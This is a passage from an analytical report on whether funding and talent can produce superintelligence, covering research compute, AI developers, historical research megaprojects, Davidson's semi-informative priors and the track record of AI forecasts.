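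The data are too weak to choose between the two. Whitfill and Wu lacked direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to work other than final training runs. An incorrect ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio had stayed constant. If the true ratio changed much over the decade, both results could be wrong, the second badly so. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that developers give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute, or at least ask managers how much faster they would work with twice as much of either.

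If compute and researchers are complements, a rich company can still buy progress, but it has to pay for more of both together. Hiring a few famous, highly paid researchers won't help much if they have to wait for chips, nor will building a huge data centre if nobody knows what to run on it.

### Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and laboratories without a product

Before its hiring spree in 2025, Meta had plenty of chips and was one of the world's biggest investors in data centres, but it had fallen behind much smaller companies. That April, an experimental version of its Llama 4 model came second on LMArena, a leaderboard on which users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, but the version Meta released to the public ranked far lower. In May, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had delayed Behemoth, the largest model in the series, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough.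 Meta then paid very high prices for researchers, which suggests that its leaders thought it was short of people, not chips. It also reorganised its AI work and spent more on computing, so later results can't show how much the new researchers contributed.

Musk's company xAI is better evidence that money produces more capable systems. It started in 2023, built the Colossus cluster and released Grok 4 in July 2025. On Ho and colleagues' scale, Grok 4 scores 2.51, the same as OpenAI's o3, which had come out three months earlier. GPT-5 followed in August and scores 2.65, a lead of 0.14 points, or about three months of progress at the frontier's usual pace.

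xAI was a new company, but with enough money it came close to the frontier in about two years. Its task was easier than that of the companies already there, because it could hire people who had built earlier models and use methods that others had published or shown to work. Its progress is strong evidence that money can bring a company close to the frontier, but it doesn't show that money can advance the frontier as easily.

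The Chinese company DeepSeek got good results with much less money and compute. It estimated that the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost about $5.6 million in chip rental. A month later it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and reported that R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. Training R1 took roughly a fifth of the compute used for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released almost two years earlier.

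The $5.6 million excludes salaries, earlier research and failed experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report that Chinese companies, like OpenAI, use only about a tenth of their research and development compute for final training runs. If that was true of V3, the total compute cost would be about $56 million, still very little by the standards of American developers. DeepSeek's success therefore shows that skilled researchers can make up for a lot of missing hardware, at least when they are following others, and that ranking developers by spending can be misleading.

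Some of the most generously funded laboratories provide no evidence about whether money produces more capable systems. Safe Superintelligence, for example, still has no product, so outsiders cannot judge how capable its systems are or whether it has made an important discovery. Totals of money raised still include all of these laboratories' funding.

### Missing ideas

Sutskever, who founded Safe Superintelligence, doubts that more scale alone would be enough to produce superintelligence. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that AI was returning to an age of research, now with much bigger computers. In his view, current models generalise far worse than people do, and making everything 100 times larger wouldn't transform them. If he is right, the formulas for loss describe improvements to a kind of system that will never be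 a superintelligence.

LeCun thinks the field needs a different method. With Goldfeder and colleagues, he favours systems that build a world model, an internal model that predicts how the world will change, and use it to plan and handle unfamiliar tasks. These systems would acquire general knowledge through self-supervised learning, which means learning to predict parts of their data without human labels. In *Situation Perception*, Yuan and Chua (2026) similarly argue that a superintelligence must be able to simulate possible situations, remember what matters and learn by acting, and that scaling language models won't supply these abilities. They propose tests for the abilities but report no experiments, so their paper doesn't show that larger language models would fail.

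Genewein and colleagues describe a more specific version of the problem, the "abstraction barrier". Today's models learn mostly from concepts that people have already worked out and written down. Genewein and colleagues think it very unlikely that a model trained on as much text as a current one, but with only the scientific knowledge people had before Newton, could reason its way to general relativity. That seems right, but a single person of that period would be just as unlikely to do it. Humanity needed centuries of experiments and many thousands of people to get there. A fairer test would give many copies of the model laboratories and time, and nobody knows how they would do.

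The usual reply is that money also pays for the search for ideas. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that if one discovery isn't enough, researchers will turn to the next obstacle. Many people are already working on known weaknesses, such as the fact that current models can't keep learning after training.

How well this reply works depends partly on where past progress came from. Genewein and colleagues attribute most gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small improvements, which a company can produce fairly predictably by hiring more people. Gundlach and colleagues instead estimate that, for language models, the move from the LSTM to the transformer supplied 72% of the gains at 2023 levels of compute (on a logarithmic scale), and a better balance between model size and data supplied most of the rest. If progress depends on two large discoveries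 in a decade, more money makes the next one more likely but doesn't make its timing predictable.

The transformer also shows why ideas are hard to separate from scale. Eight researchers published it in 2017. Most of them worked at Google, which could afford to let them look for it. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, its advantage over the older design was small in small models and grew with compute, so a poor laboratory could have invented it without discovering how good it was. Even people who think scaling has reached its limits therefore need large computers to find out which new ideas are worth pursuing. Sutskever, for example, has raised billions of dollars to look for the ideas he thinks are missing.

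## How often well-funded research programmes have succeeded

Large research programmes have a mixed record. The United States built an atomic bomb in about three years and put people on the Moon in eight, but after more than fifty years of large-scale cancer research it still has no general cure. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that humanity mostly succeeds when it puts its best minds and resources into something it knows to be possible. They don't count cases, so their claim depends on the examples people remember, and successes are easier to remember.

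### Nine programmes and their costs

The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) puts the Manhattan Project at $22 billion and Apollo at $98 billion in 2008 dollars. Consumer prices have risen by a little over half since then, so those figures are about $35 billion and $150 billion today. TechRadar, citing Reuters, gives a similar figure for the Manhattan Project but $250–300 billion for Apollo. Estimates for Apollo vary with the price index and how much of NASA's other spending they include. The US National Human Genome Research Institute's *Human Genome Project FAQ* puts that project's cost at $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. Most of the smaller shares of GDP below are rough calculations from annual budgets.

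| Programme | Stated goal | Cost in today's dollars | Peak share of GDP | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | Build an atomic bomb | About $35 billion | 0.4% | 1944 | First test in July 1945 |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | Land people on the Moon and return them safely | $150–300 billion | 0.4% | End of 1969 | First landing in July 1969 |
| Human Genome Project, 1990–2003 | Sequence the human genome | About $7 billion | Under 0.01% | 2005 | 92% sequenced by 2003 |
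| US energy research, from 1974 | End dependence on foreign energy, among other goals | About $180 billion by 2008 | 0.1% | 1980 | Missed; net energy exporter since 2019 |
| War on Cancer, from 1971 | Find a cure for cancer | Over $150 billion by 2010 | About 0.04% | 1976 | Better treatments, no general cure |
| US magnetic fusion, from the 1950s | Run a demonstration power plant | Tens of billions | Under 0.02% | 2000 | No power plant |
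| Human Brain Project, 2013–23 | Simulate a human brain | Under $1 billion | Under 0.001% (EU) | About 2023 | Brain atlases and software, no full simulation |
| Fifth Generation, 1982–92 | Computers that reason and converse | About $1 billion | About 0.002% (Japan) | 1992 | Fast special-purpose computers |
| Strategic Computing, 1983–93 | Machine intelligence for military use | About $3 billion | About 0.003% | 1993 | Goal dropped |

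Three of the nine programmes reached their goal at roughly the planned time, and the amount spent doesn't explain which three did. The Human Genome Project cost a fifth as much as the Manhattan Project, while cancer research and energy research each cost several times as much.

Even the successes count as successes only if missed budgets and deadlines are overlooked. Planners first expected the Manhattan Project to cost $148 million and finish in 1944. It cost 15 times as much at the prices of the day, and the first bomb went off two months after the surrender of Germany, which the scientists had feared would build one first. The project would have failed on its original budget, but in early 1944 the leaders of Congress gave the War Department what the Congressional Research Service describes as essentially a "blank check", without knowing what it was for.

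The Human Genome Project finished two years early because its scientists stopped at 92% of the genome. According to NHGRI's *Human Genome Project*, the methods of 2003 could not sequence the rest, which another group completed only in 2022. The work was 17 years late when measured against a committee's 1988 goal of sequencing the entire genome. Hardly anyone criticizes the project for this, since 92% of a genome is very useful.

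Spending on superintelligence research is harder to compare. According to Fortune (2026), the investment firm Apollo Global Management expected the largest data-centre operators to invest about $646 billion in 2026, or 2% of US GDP. That is five times the peak share of either the Manhattan Project or the Moon programme, but most of that money pays for ordinary computing. Anthropic's $12 billion a year for research and internal compute is about 0.04% of GDP, close to the peak for the War on Cancer. The Moon programme cost about as much in an average year, and Anthropic is only one of several developers. So the effort is already as large as these programmes in dollars, though probably smaller than their peaks as a share of the economy.

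### Programmes that missed their goals

In January 1971 President Richard Nixon began the War on Cancer by calling for the kind of "concentrated effort that split the atom and took man to the moon" (quoted in *Cell Fusion in the War on Cancer*). *The war on cancer* (Brennan, Federico and Dyer, 2010) reports that he wanted a cure by 1976. By 2010, after more than $100 billion of spending, the age-adjusted death rate from cancer among adults had fallen by less than 5%. The death rate from heart disease, for which no such campaign had been declared, had fallen by more than 64%.

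Cancer research has produced important advances. *Genome Chaos, Information Creation, and Cancer Emergence* lists immunotherapy, the vaccine against the virus that causes cervical cancer, and imatinib, a drug for one form of leukaemia. Cancer death rates have fallen considerably further since 2010, partly because fewer people smoke. But *What Are the Reasons for Continuing Failures in Cancer Therapy?* notes that cancer was still the second-leading cause of death in the United States half a century after Congress passed the National Cancer Act.

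Nixon used the comparison again in November 1973, when he promised independence from foreign energy by 1980 "in the spirit of Apollo, with the determination of the Manhattan Project". The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, one of the best-known programmes that followed, was a federal body set up to support plants private companies thought too risky. It closed in 1986 after oil prices fell and the Reagan administration lost interest. The United States became a net energy exporter in 2019, mainly because private companies had learned to extract oil and gas from shale.

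Fusion is the most awkward case for Yudkowsky and Soares, because scientists knew it was possible. It powers the Sun, and the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in 1952. A 1980 US law set the goal of a demonstration power plant by 2000, but no fusion plant sells electricity today. In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules of energy out of a fuel pellet after hitting it with 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid.

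Supporters of fusion answer that Congress never provided the money planned in the 1980 law. They have a point, but people could say something similar about most of the other failures in the table. If every failure is put down to a lack of effort, no failure can count against the claim that serious efforts succeed. Nobody can then use the claim to predict whether a current effort is serious enough to succeed.

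Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who founded the Human Brain Project, said in 2009 that researchers could build a working model of a human brain within ten years. The European Union backed the project in 2013 with a planned budget of more than €1 billion. The following year, hundreds of neuroscientists signed a letter of protest, many of them because they thought a full simulation was premature. The project changed its leaders and lowered its aims.

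### Two earlier attempts at machine intelligence

Governments have paid for two large programmes to build intelligent machines. Japan's trade ministry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to produce, within ten years, computers that could draw inferences, translate and hold a conversation. Its researchers chose logic programming, in which people write down facts and rules and the computer deduces what follows. They built computers with hundreds of processors that made deductions very quickly, but the hard part was writing down enough knowledge for the deductions to be useful. Ordinary computers also improved so fast that few people wanted a special machine, and in 1992 the ministry offered the software to anyone for free.

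The American military research agency DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, partly because it feared Japan would take the lead in computing. The agency planned a self-driving vehicle for the army, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help the navy manage battles. It expected better chips to support better software, which would make all three possible. In their 2002 history of the programme, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman describe how the parts never worked together as planned. DARPA cut back the AI work in the late 1980s and shifted its attention to high-performance computing, where it had done better.

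Both programmes relied on hand-written rules, and more money would have produced more of them. Both also had very little computing power by present standards, so even researchers who preferred neural networks couldn't have built a modern language model. Their failure is weak evidence that today's methods will fail, but better evidence that a whole field of talented people can be confident about the wrong method for a decade.

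Still, computers now converse and translate, and driverless cars carry paying passengers. Other people reached these goals decades later by other methods. This is fairly good evidence that superintelligence will come eventually, but it is discouraging for an investor who needs it within ten years.

### What the successful programmes had in common

The scientists behind the three successes knew roughly what they had to do. By the end of 1942, physicists in Chicago had run a controlled chain reaction, and the remaining problems were producing enough fuel and setting it off properly. Nobody knew which fuel would be easier to produce, so the Manhattan Project paid for both uranium and plutonium. Apollo's engineers relied on Newton's laws, and biologists had been sequencing DNA since the 1970s, before the Human Genome Project began. Cancer researchers in 1971, by contrast, had barely begun to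 identify the genes that make a cell cancerous.

AI researchers are closer to the cancer researchers, since they have no theory of what a superintelligence requires. But research can succeed without such a theory. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises a 2008 article in *Nature* by Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson, who compared vaccination with teaching children to read. The first vaccine came from folk wisdom and trial and error, and researchers have been improving on it for two centuries. Teaching reading has no comparable core technology, and a century of research has not shown any one method to be clearly best.

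Sarewitz and Nelson concluded that research is most likely to solve a problem when three conditions hold. The technology itself has to produce most of the solution, so that it works even when people use it unskilfully. People have to be able to judge the results by criteria that hardly anyone disputes. And researchers should be improving a standardised technical core that already exists. AI has such a core in the transformer and its usual training methods. Whether that helps depends on whether a superintelligence would be an improved version of today's models. If Sutskever is right that the field is missing important ideas, part of the work is finding a new core, which Sarewitz and Nelson expected to be slow and quite likely to fail.

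A testable end point also helped. It was easy to tell whether the bomb had exploded and whether the astronauts had come home. The Congressional Research Service contrasts these goals with energy research, which had to make energy cheap, clean and varied at once, although the cheapest source is often not the cleanest. Superintelligence has several competing definitions and no agreed test, so a developer can't easily tell how much work remains and may be tempted to claim success early.

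AI seems to compare best with other research programmes in how much its developers gain from partial success. Geneticists practised on the small genomes of bacteria, yeast and worms before they sequenced most of the human one, and the Department of Energy's *Research Goals* records a rough human draft in June 2000, a year ahead of schedule. AI developers gain even more from unfinished work, because they can test each model on thousands of tasks, learn from the results and sell the model to pay for the next one. A fusion reactor that falls slightly short of the required conditions produces no electricity to sell. This feedback is the best reason to think that the current effort will do better than the Fifth Generation project, whose machines found few buyers. But it also steers developers towards what customers want, which may be a cheap and reliable assistant rather than superintelligence.

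Apollo and the Manhattan Project each had one customer, the US government, which didn't need the product to make a profit. Energy research had to produce something that private companies would buy, and falling oil prices could make a working plant unprofitable. AI developers face the same commercial test, but they already have customers. They also face local opposition to data centres, whereas the two government programmes could largely ignore their effects on the environment.

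Both government programmes also began as responses to an enemy, and a similar fear of China and of rival companies now encourages spending on AI. Such motives can fade. In all three American efforts that the Congressional Research Service studied, funding rose rapidly and then fell rapidly. Apollo's budget peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing.

### Choosing which programmes to count

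A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new case is to succeed. The estimate for superintelligence depends heavily on which class is used. Of the nine programmes in the table, three succeeded roughly on time, or about six if we include goals that somebody else reached later. Of the four programmes whose goals rested on well-established basic science, all but fusion succeeded. Neither of the two AI programmes succeeded, and neither did the two that Nixon promoted by comparing them with Apollo and the Manhattan Project. Nixon's comparison is arguably the closest match to today's argument about superintelligence, which also uses famous successes to predict a new one.

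None of these fractions is a reliable estimate, because the nine programmes are not a random sample. They are famous, and programmes mostly become famous by succeeding or by failing expensively. Suppose governments and companies start 100 ambitious programmes and 20 succeed. If people remember half of the successes and one in twenty of the failures, they will remember ten successes and four failures, and conclude that 71% of such programmes succeed.

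A list compiled before the results are known avoids this bias. Drug development has such a list, because companies generally have to register clinical trials in advance. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human testing reaches the market, even though each seemed promising enough to justify the expense. A single drug is a much smaller bet than a research field, which can try hundreds of drugs. But nobody has a comparable register of research fields with ambitious goals, including those whose goals were quietly abandoned.

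Hindsight can also bias which programmes are counted as having goals that were known to be possible. Before 1945 some excellent physicists doubted that anyone could build a usable atomic bomb, and they would have disputed that it belonged in this class. Superintelligence meets the condition only in part, because the human brain shows that human-level intelligence is possible but not that something far better is.

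### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, turned this sort of reasoning into a calculation in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). To estimate when AGI would arrive, he imagined somebody who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that founded AI as a field. Each year this person learns only how much effort went into AI research and that nobody has built AGI yet. Forecasters call this approach an outside view, because it relies on similar past cases and ignores the details of the present one.

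The starting point is a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for events with an unknown but constant probability. If every probability between 0 and 1 seems equally likely at first, then after s successes in n trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is (s + 1) / (n + 2). This equals the success rate after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

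Applied to AI, Laplace's rule is absurdly optimistic. It gives the Dartmouth researchers a 50% chance of AGI in their first year and 91% within ten. Davidson kept the imaginary success but added many more imaginary failures, to reflect the fact that ambitious projects rarely succeed at once. Let v be the number of imaginary (or "virtual") failures and n the number of real ones. The chance that the next trial succeeds is then

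1 / (v + n + 1)

and the chance that it fails is (v + n) / (v + n + 1). Each further failure adds one to both the top and the bottom. The chance that the next m trials all fail is therefore

(v + n)/(v + n + 1) × (v + n + 1)/(v + n + 2) × … × (v + n + m − 1)/(v + n + m)

The top of each fraction cancels the bottom of the one before, which leaves (v + n) / (v + n + m). Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of at least one success:

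P(success within m trials) = m / (v + n + m)

Davidson's central choice was v = 299, which makes the chance of success 1 in 300 in the first year and about 25% within the first century, with a median wait of 299 years. By the end of 2026, AI research had gone 70 years without producing AGI, at least by Davidson's definition. That puts the chance of AGI in the ten years from 2027 to 2036 at 10 / (299 + 70 + 10) = 10/379, or about 2.6%. When Davidson calculated the chance of AGI by 2036 at the end of 2020, there had been 64 years without AGI and 16 years remained, which gave 16/379, or 4.2%. The denominator is the same in both calculations, so the estimate has dropped only because six of the sixteen years have passed.

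Seventy years without AGI lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370, because someone who expected AGI to take centuries learns little from its absence so far. The choice of v matters far more, and Davidson based it on four reference classes.

Davidson thought the most relevant class was ambitious goals that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to reach. He listed 11 successes in it, with a median completion time of 75 years, and acknowledged that a list of successes is a biased sample. The second class was technologies that transformed work and society, which are so rare that he put the chance of success in the first year below 1 in 130. The third was notable mathematical conjectures, which mathematicians resolve at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year. He thought this class the least informative, although it had the best data. The fourth, transformative technologies that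 scientists are now pursuing, served as a check on the method. If there are ten of these and the method implies that scientists will soon complete several, the chances it gives are too high. He called all these arguments fairly weak.

| First-year chance | Basis in Davidson's report | Chance of AGI in 2027–2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | Optimistic estimate from scientific fields with ambitious goals | 7.8% |
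| 1 in 100 | Top of his preferred range | 5.6% |
| 1 in 170 | Mathematical conjectures | 4.0% |
| 1 in 300 | Central estimate | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Bottom of his preferred range | 0.9% |
| 1 in 3,000 | The lowest he thought easy to justify | 0.3% |

With 70 failures on record, the answer cannot exceed 10/80, or 12.5%, whatever the value of v. Getting a higher figure requires starting the count later or counting something other than years. If serious work began with AlexNet in 2012, for example, there are only 14 failures. Combined with the optimistic first-year chance of 1 in 50, that gives 10 / (49 + 14 + 10), or 13.7%.

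### Counting research effort and compute

A calendar year is a crude unit, because researchers did far more AI research in 2026 than in 1966. Davidson's second version counts each 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far as one trial. He assumed that an ordinary research field grows by 4.3% a year, and that the calendar-year estimate suits such a field. AI research had been growing by about 11% a year, judging by published papers. At that rate, it goes through about 2.5 times as many trials a year as an ordinary field.

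So each year of AI research counts as about 2.5 ordinary years. The 70 years of failure become 174, and the next ten years become 25. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 25 / (299 + 174 + 25), or about 5%. The chance rises because the numerator is 2.5 times as large, while the denominator grows by only about a third. Most of the denominator is the 299 imaginary failures, which stay the same.

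In the third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run to date. One of Davidson's calculations treats five doublings of compute as equal to one doubling of total research effort, so each doubling of compute counts as about 3.3 ordinary years. He started from the compute that a dollar could buy in 1956. Compute has doubled about 69 times from that level to Grok 4, which counts as 228 ordinary years of failure. In his high-spending scenario, somebody spends $100 billion on a training run by 2036, which would buy roughly 6.5 × 10^29 FLOP. That is about ten more doublings from Grok 4, or 34 ordinary years, and the resulting probability is 34 / (299 + 228 + 34), or about 6%. If a developer has already trained a larger model in private, fewer doublings remain and the probability is slightly lower.

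| What counts as a trial | Failures so far, in ordinary years | Trials in 2027–2036, in ordinary years | Chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 70 | 10 | 2.6% |
| Research effort | 174 | 25 | 5.0% |
| Largest training run | 228 | 34 | 6.1% |

Converting everything into ordinary years simplifies Davidson's method a little, but the results are within about one percentage point of his for 2021 to 2036, the period he used. His central estimate for compute was higher, at 15%, partly because he gave half the weight to versions that start counting only when computers became powerful enough to compare with the brain, and so leave out most of the failures. Averaging over all his versions, he estimated about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and about a 20% chance by 2100.

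In the compute version, Davidson's cautious scenario has the largest training run reaching about 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2036. Grok 4 came close to that in July 2025, so developers have used up about 15 years' worth of his cautious trials in five. These count as failures under the rule and lower the chance for each remaining trial, even though the same five years look like rapid progress to someone who follows the technology.

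### What the method leaves out

The assumption of a constant chance per trial is false, since nobody could have built AGI in 1957 but somebody might in 2030. Davidson tested versions in which AGI requires several achievements. If the chance of success within the first century stays the same, these versions give slightly higher figures for the near future because they assign less probability to the early years and more to later ones. His estimate rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two required achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. These versions assume that nobody knows how many achievements are still missing. If several clearly are, the chance in the next few years should be lower.

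Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) takes Davidson's method as a reason not to dismiss AGI within this century, but notes that it depends very heavily on subjective choices of reference class. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats the method as a check on forecasts that model AI technology directly, since those forecasts may all make the same mistake, such as assuming that compute is what matters. The method usually gives later dates than they do, though some inputs narrow the gap considerably.

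Laplace ran into a similar problem with his best-known example. He believed the Earth was about 5,000 years old, so he used the rule to calculate the chance that the Sun would rise the next day after 1,826,213 sunrises. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) notes that many critics called the answer absurd and ignored his explanation that anyone who understood why the Sun rises should be far more confident. The rule describes what to believe from the record alone, and a person who knows more should use that knowledge too.

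Most people know more about AI than Davidson's isolated observer. In 2021 Davidson thought this extra knowledge should lower estimates for the next few years, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. The case for lowering them is much weaker now, and the extra knowledge could easily be a reason to raise them instead. The observer would give the same 2.6% whether current systems could barely write a sentence or were one improvement short of AGI, so someone who has seen those systems has good reason to move a long way from that figure.

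All these percentages are for AGI. Davidson's definition of AGI is demanding: programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Even so, such a system could fall far short of superintelligence as Genewein and colleagues define it. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2036, and superintelligence then has a 50% chance of following within the same period, the chance of superintelligence by then is 2.5%. We can't estimate the second probability from past research programmes, because none of them produced AGI.

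## How quickly AI milestones arrived compared with forecasts

Unlike Davidson's imaginary observer, who knows only that nobody has built AGI yet, real forecasters have watched AI systems improve, and many of their forecasts can now be checked against what happened. The fifth premise of the argument from money and talent, that AI has passed its tests sooner than forecasters expected, is largely true for tests of mathematics and exam knowledge. But the record also includes predictions that machines would soon replace radiologists or drivers, which were much too optimistic.

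### How to score a forecast

The Brier score is the usual way to score a yes-or-no forecast. It is the squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

For example, a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were during 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the median answers as 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for helping to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The scores are (1 − 0.60)² = 0.16, (1 − 0.65)² = 0.12 and (1 − 0.30)² = 0.49, which average 0.26. Two of the median forecasts were above 50%, but the 30% forecast for weapons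 made the average slightly worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 50% every time.

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) compared language models with people on 464 forecasting questions. The best models apparently did better than the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus, but still significantly worse than expert forecasters.

A careful forecaster predicting a number, such as next year's best score on a test, gives a range as well as a best guess. If the forecaster is well calibrated, about nine in ten of their 90% ranges will contain the right number. Many predictions about AI give no date, so nobody can score them.

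### Forecasts that were too slow

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks, or standard tests. The best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, was then 6.9%. The forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by 30 June 2022, but it reached 50.3% (Steinhardt 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*). They had forecast a score of just over 50% for 2025, which Steinhardt had found surprisingly high, so AI systems got there three years early. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions at levels from secondary school to professional qualifications, the forecasters expected 57.1% and the best system scored about 68%. The forecasters had considered both results very unlikely.

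Whether the forecast was too low or too high depended on the exact date. Google's researchers published the 50.3% result on the day the question closed. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, puts the previous record at 7%, so the same forecast would have been too high a day earlier. Still, hardly anyone had thought such a jump likely. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026, and the group gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50%.

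Progress on the other two benchmarks was closer to what forecasters expected. AI systems improved somewhat faster than expected at recognising what happens in videos, and somewhat more slowly than expected at resisting images altered to fool them.

By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. This time Steinhardt had published his own forecasts, and both scores fell well within his ranges and those of the Metaculus crowd. The contest's professional forecasters again predicted far too low a score on MMLU. Two results don't prove much, but they suggest that people who took the first miss seriously could avoid repeating it.

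The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 with 169 participants, some of them specialists and some "superforecasters", who have excellent forecasting records on other subjects. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities they had assigned to AI developments that later occurred.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
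| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.95 and the specialists' was 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1. An event with a 2.3% chance happens about once in 43 times, so one such miss could be bad luck. Four misses in the same direction are harder to attribute to luck, but they weren't independent, because anyone who underestimated how quickly language models would learn to reason was likely to get all four questions wrong.

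The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to be capturing 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, but the actual amount was about 10,000. Across all the questions that could be checked, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

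Sometimes a forecast was too slow because of a single wrong number. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published an influential report that used trends in compute to estimate when AI would transform the world. In a retrospective quoted in the online discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the writer Scott Alexander finds that she was close on spending and on the price of compute. But she assumed that algorithmic efficiency would improve by 30% a year, and he puts the real figure at 200%. Over five years, that is the difference between algorithms becoming 3.7 times as efficient and 243 times as efficient. Her figure came mainly from a study of how little compute researchers needed to match AlexNet, which by then was easy to match, with most of the gains already made. Cotra had warned that she was least sure of this part of the report. She later came third out of 421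 people in the AI Digest survey.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, made two of the field's best-known predictions. In 1957 he expected a computer to be the world chess champion within ten years, which was 30 years too early. In 1965 he wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but by 1985 they could do very little of it. Good's prediction of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, also from 1965, failed too.

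In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research group had built AlexNet, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. Both periods have passed. In 2025 the journalist Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* that American training programmes were offering a record 1,208 places in radiology and that radiologists were the country's second-best-paid medical specialists. Software could spot many conditions in scans, but it often did worse in a new hospital than in tests, and reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. Hinton told *The New York Times* that year that he had been talking only about image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

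Carmakers and technology companies made similar mistakes. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have fully autonomous cars carrying paying passengers by 2021, but it closed its self-driving venture in 2022. Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it had none by then. Alphabet's Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, but only in part of Phoenix, and it took years to reach a handful of other cities. A car that drives well 99% of the time still needs much more work, because it also has to cope with rare situations and a single bad mistake can kill someone.

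Some more recent predictions failed too. *2025 in AI predictions*, an online retrospective, grades Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 as mostly false, but notes that AI systems' uneven abilities make the claim hard to judge. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, but no model solved any of these seven famous mathematical problems that year.

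In late November 2026, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. If the result holds up, McLau was wrong only about the company and the date, which was about a year too early.

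### AI 2027 and other forecasts for 2025

Forecasters in the AI Digest survey expected rapid progress. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. If people with such expectations underestimate progress, general scepticism about AI doesn't explain the error.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
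| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
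| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two forecasts were almost exactly right, partly because OpenAI announced its o3 model around the time the survey opened. The model raised the record on FrontierMath from 2% to 24% and on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7%. The largest error was in the revenue forecast. Many forecasters assumed revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold.

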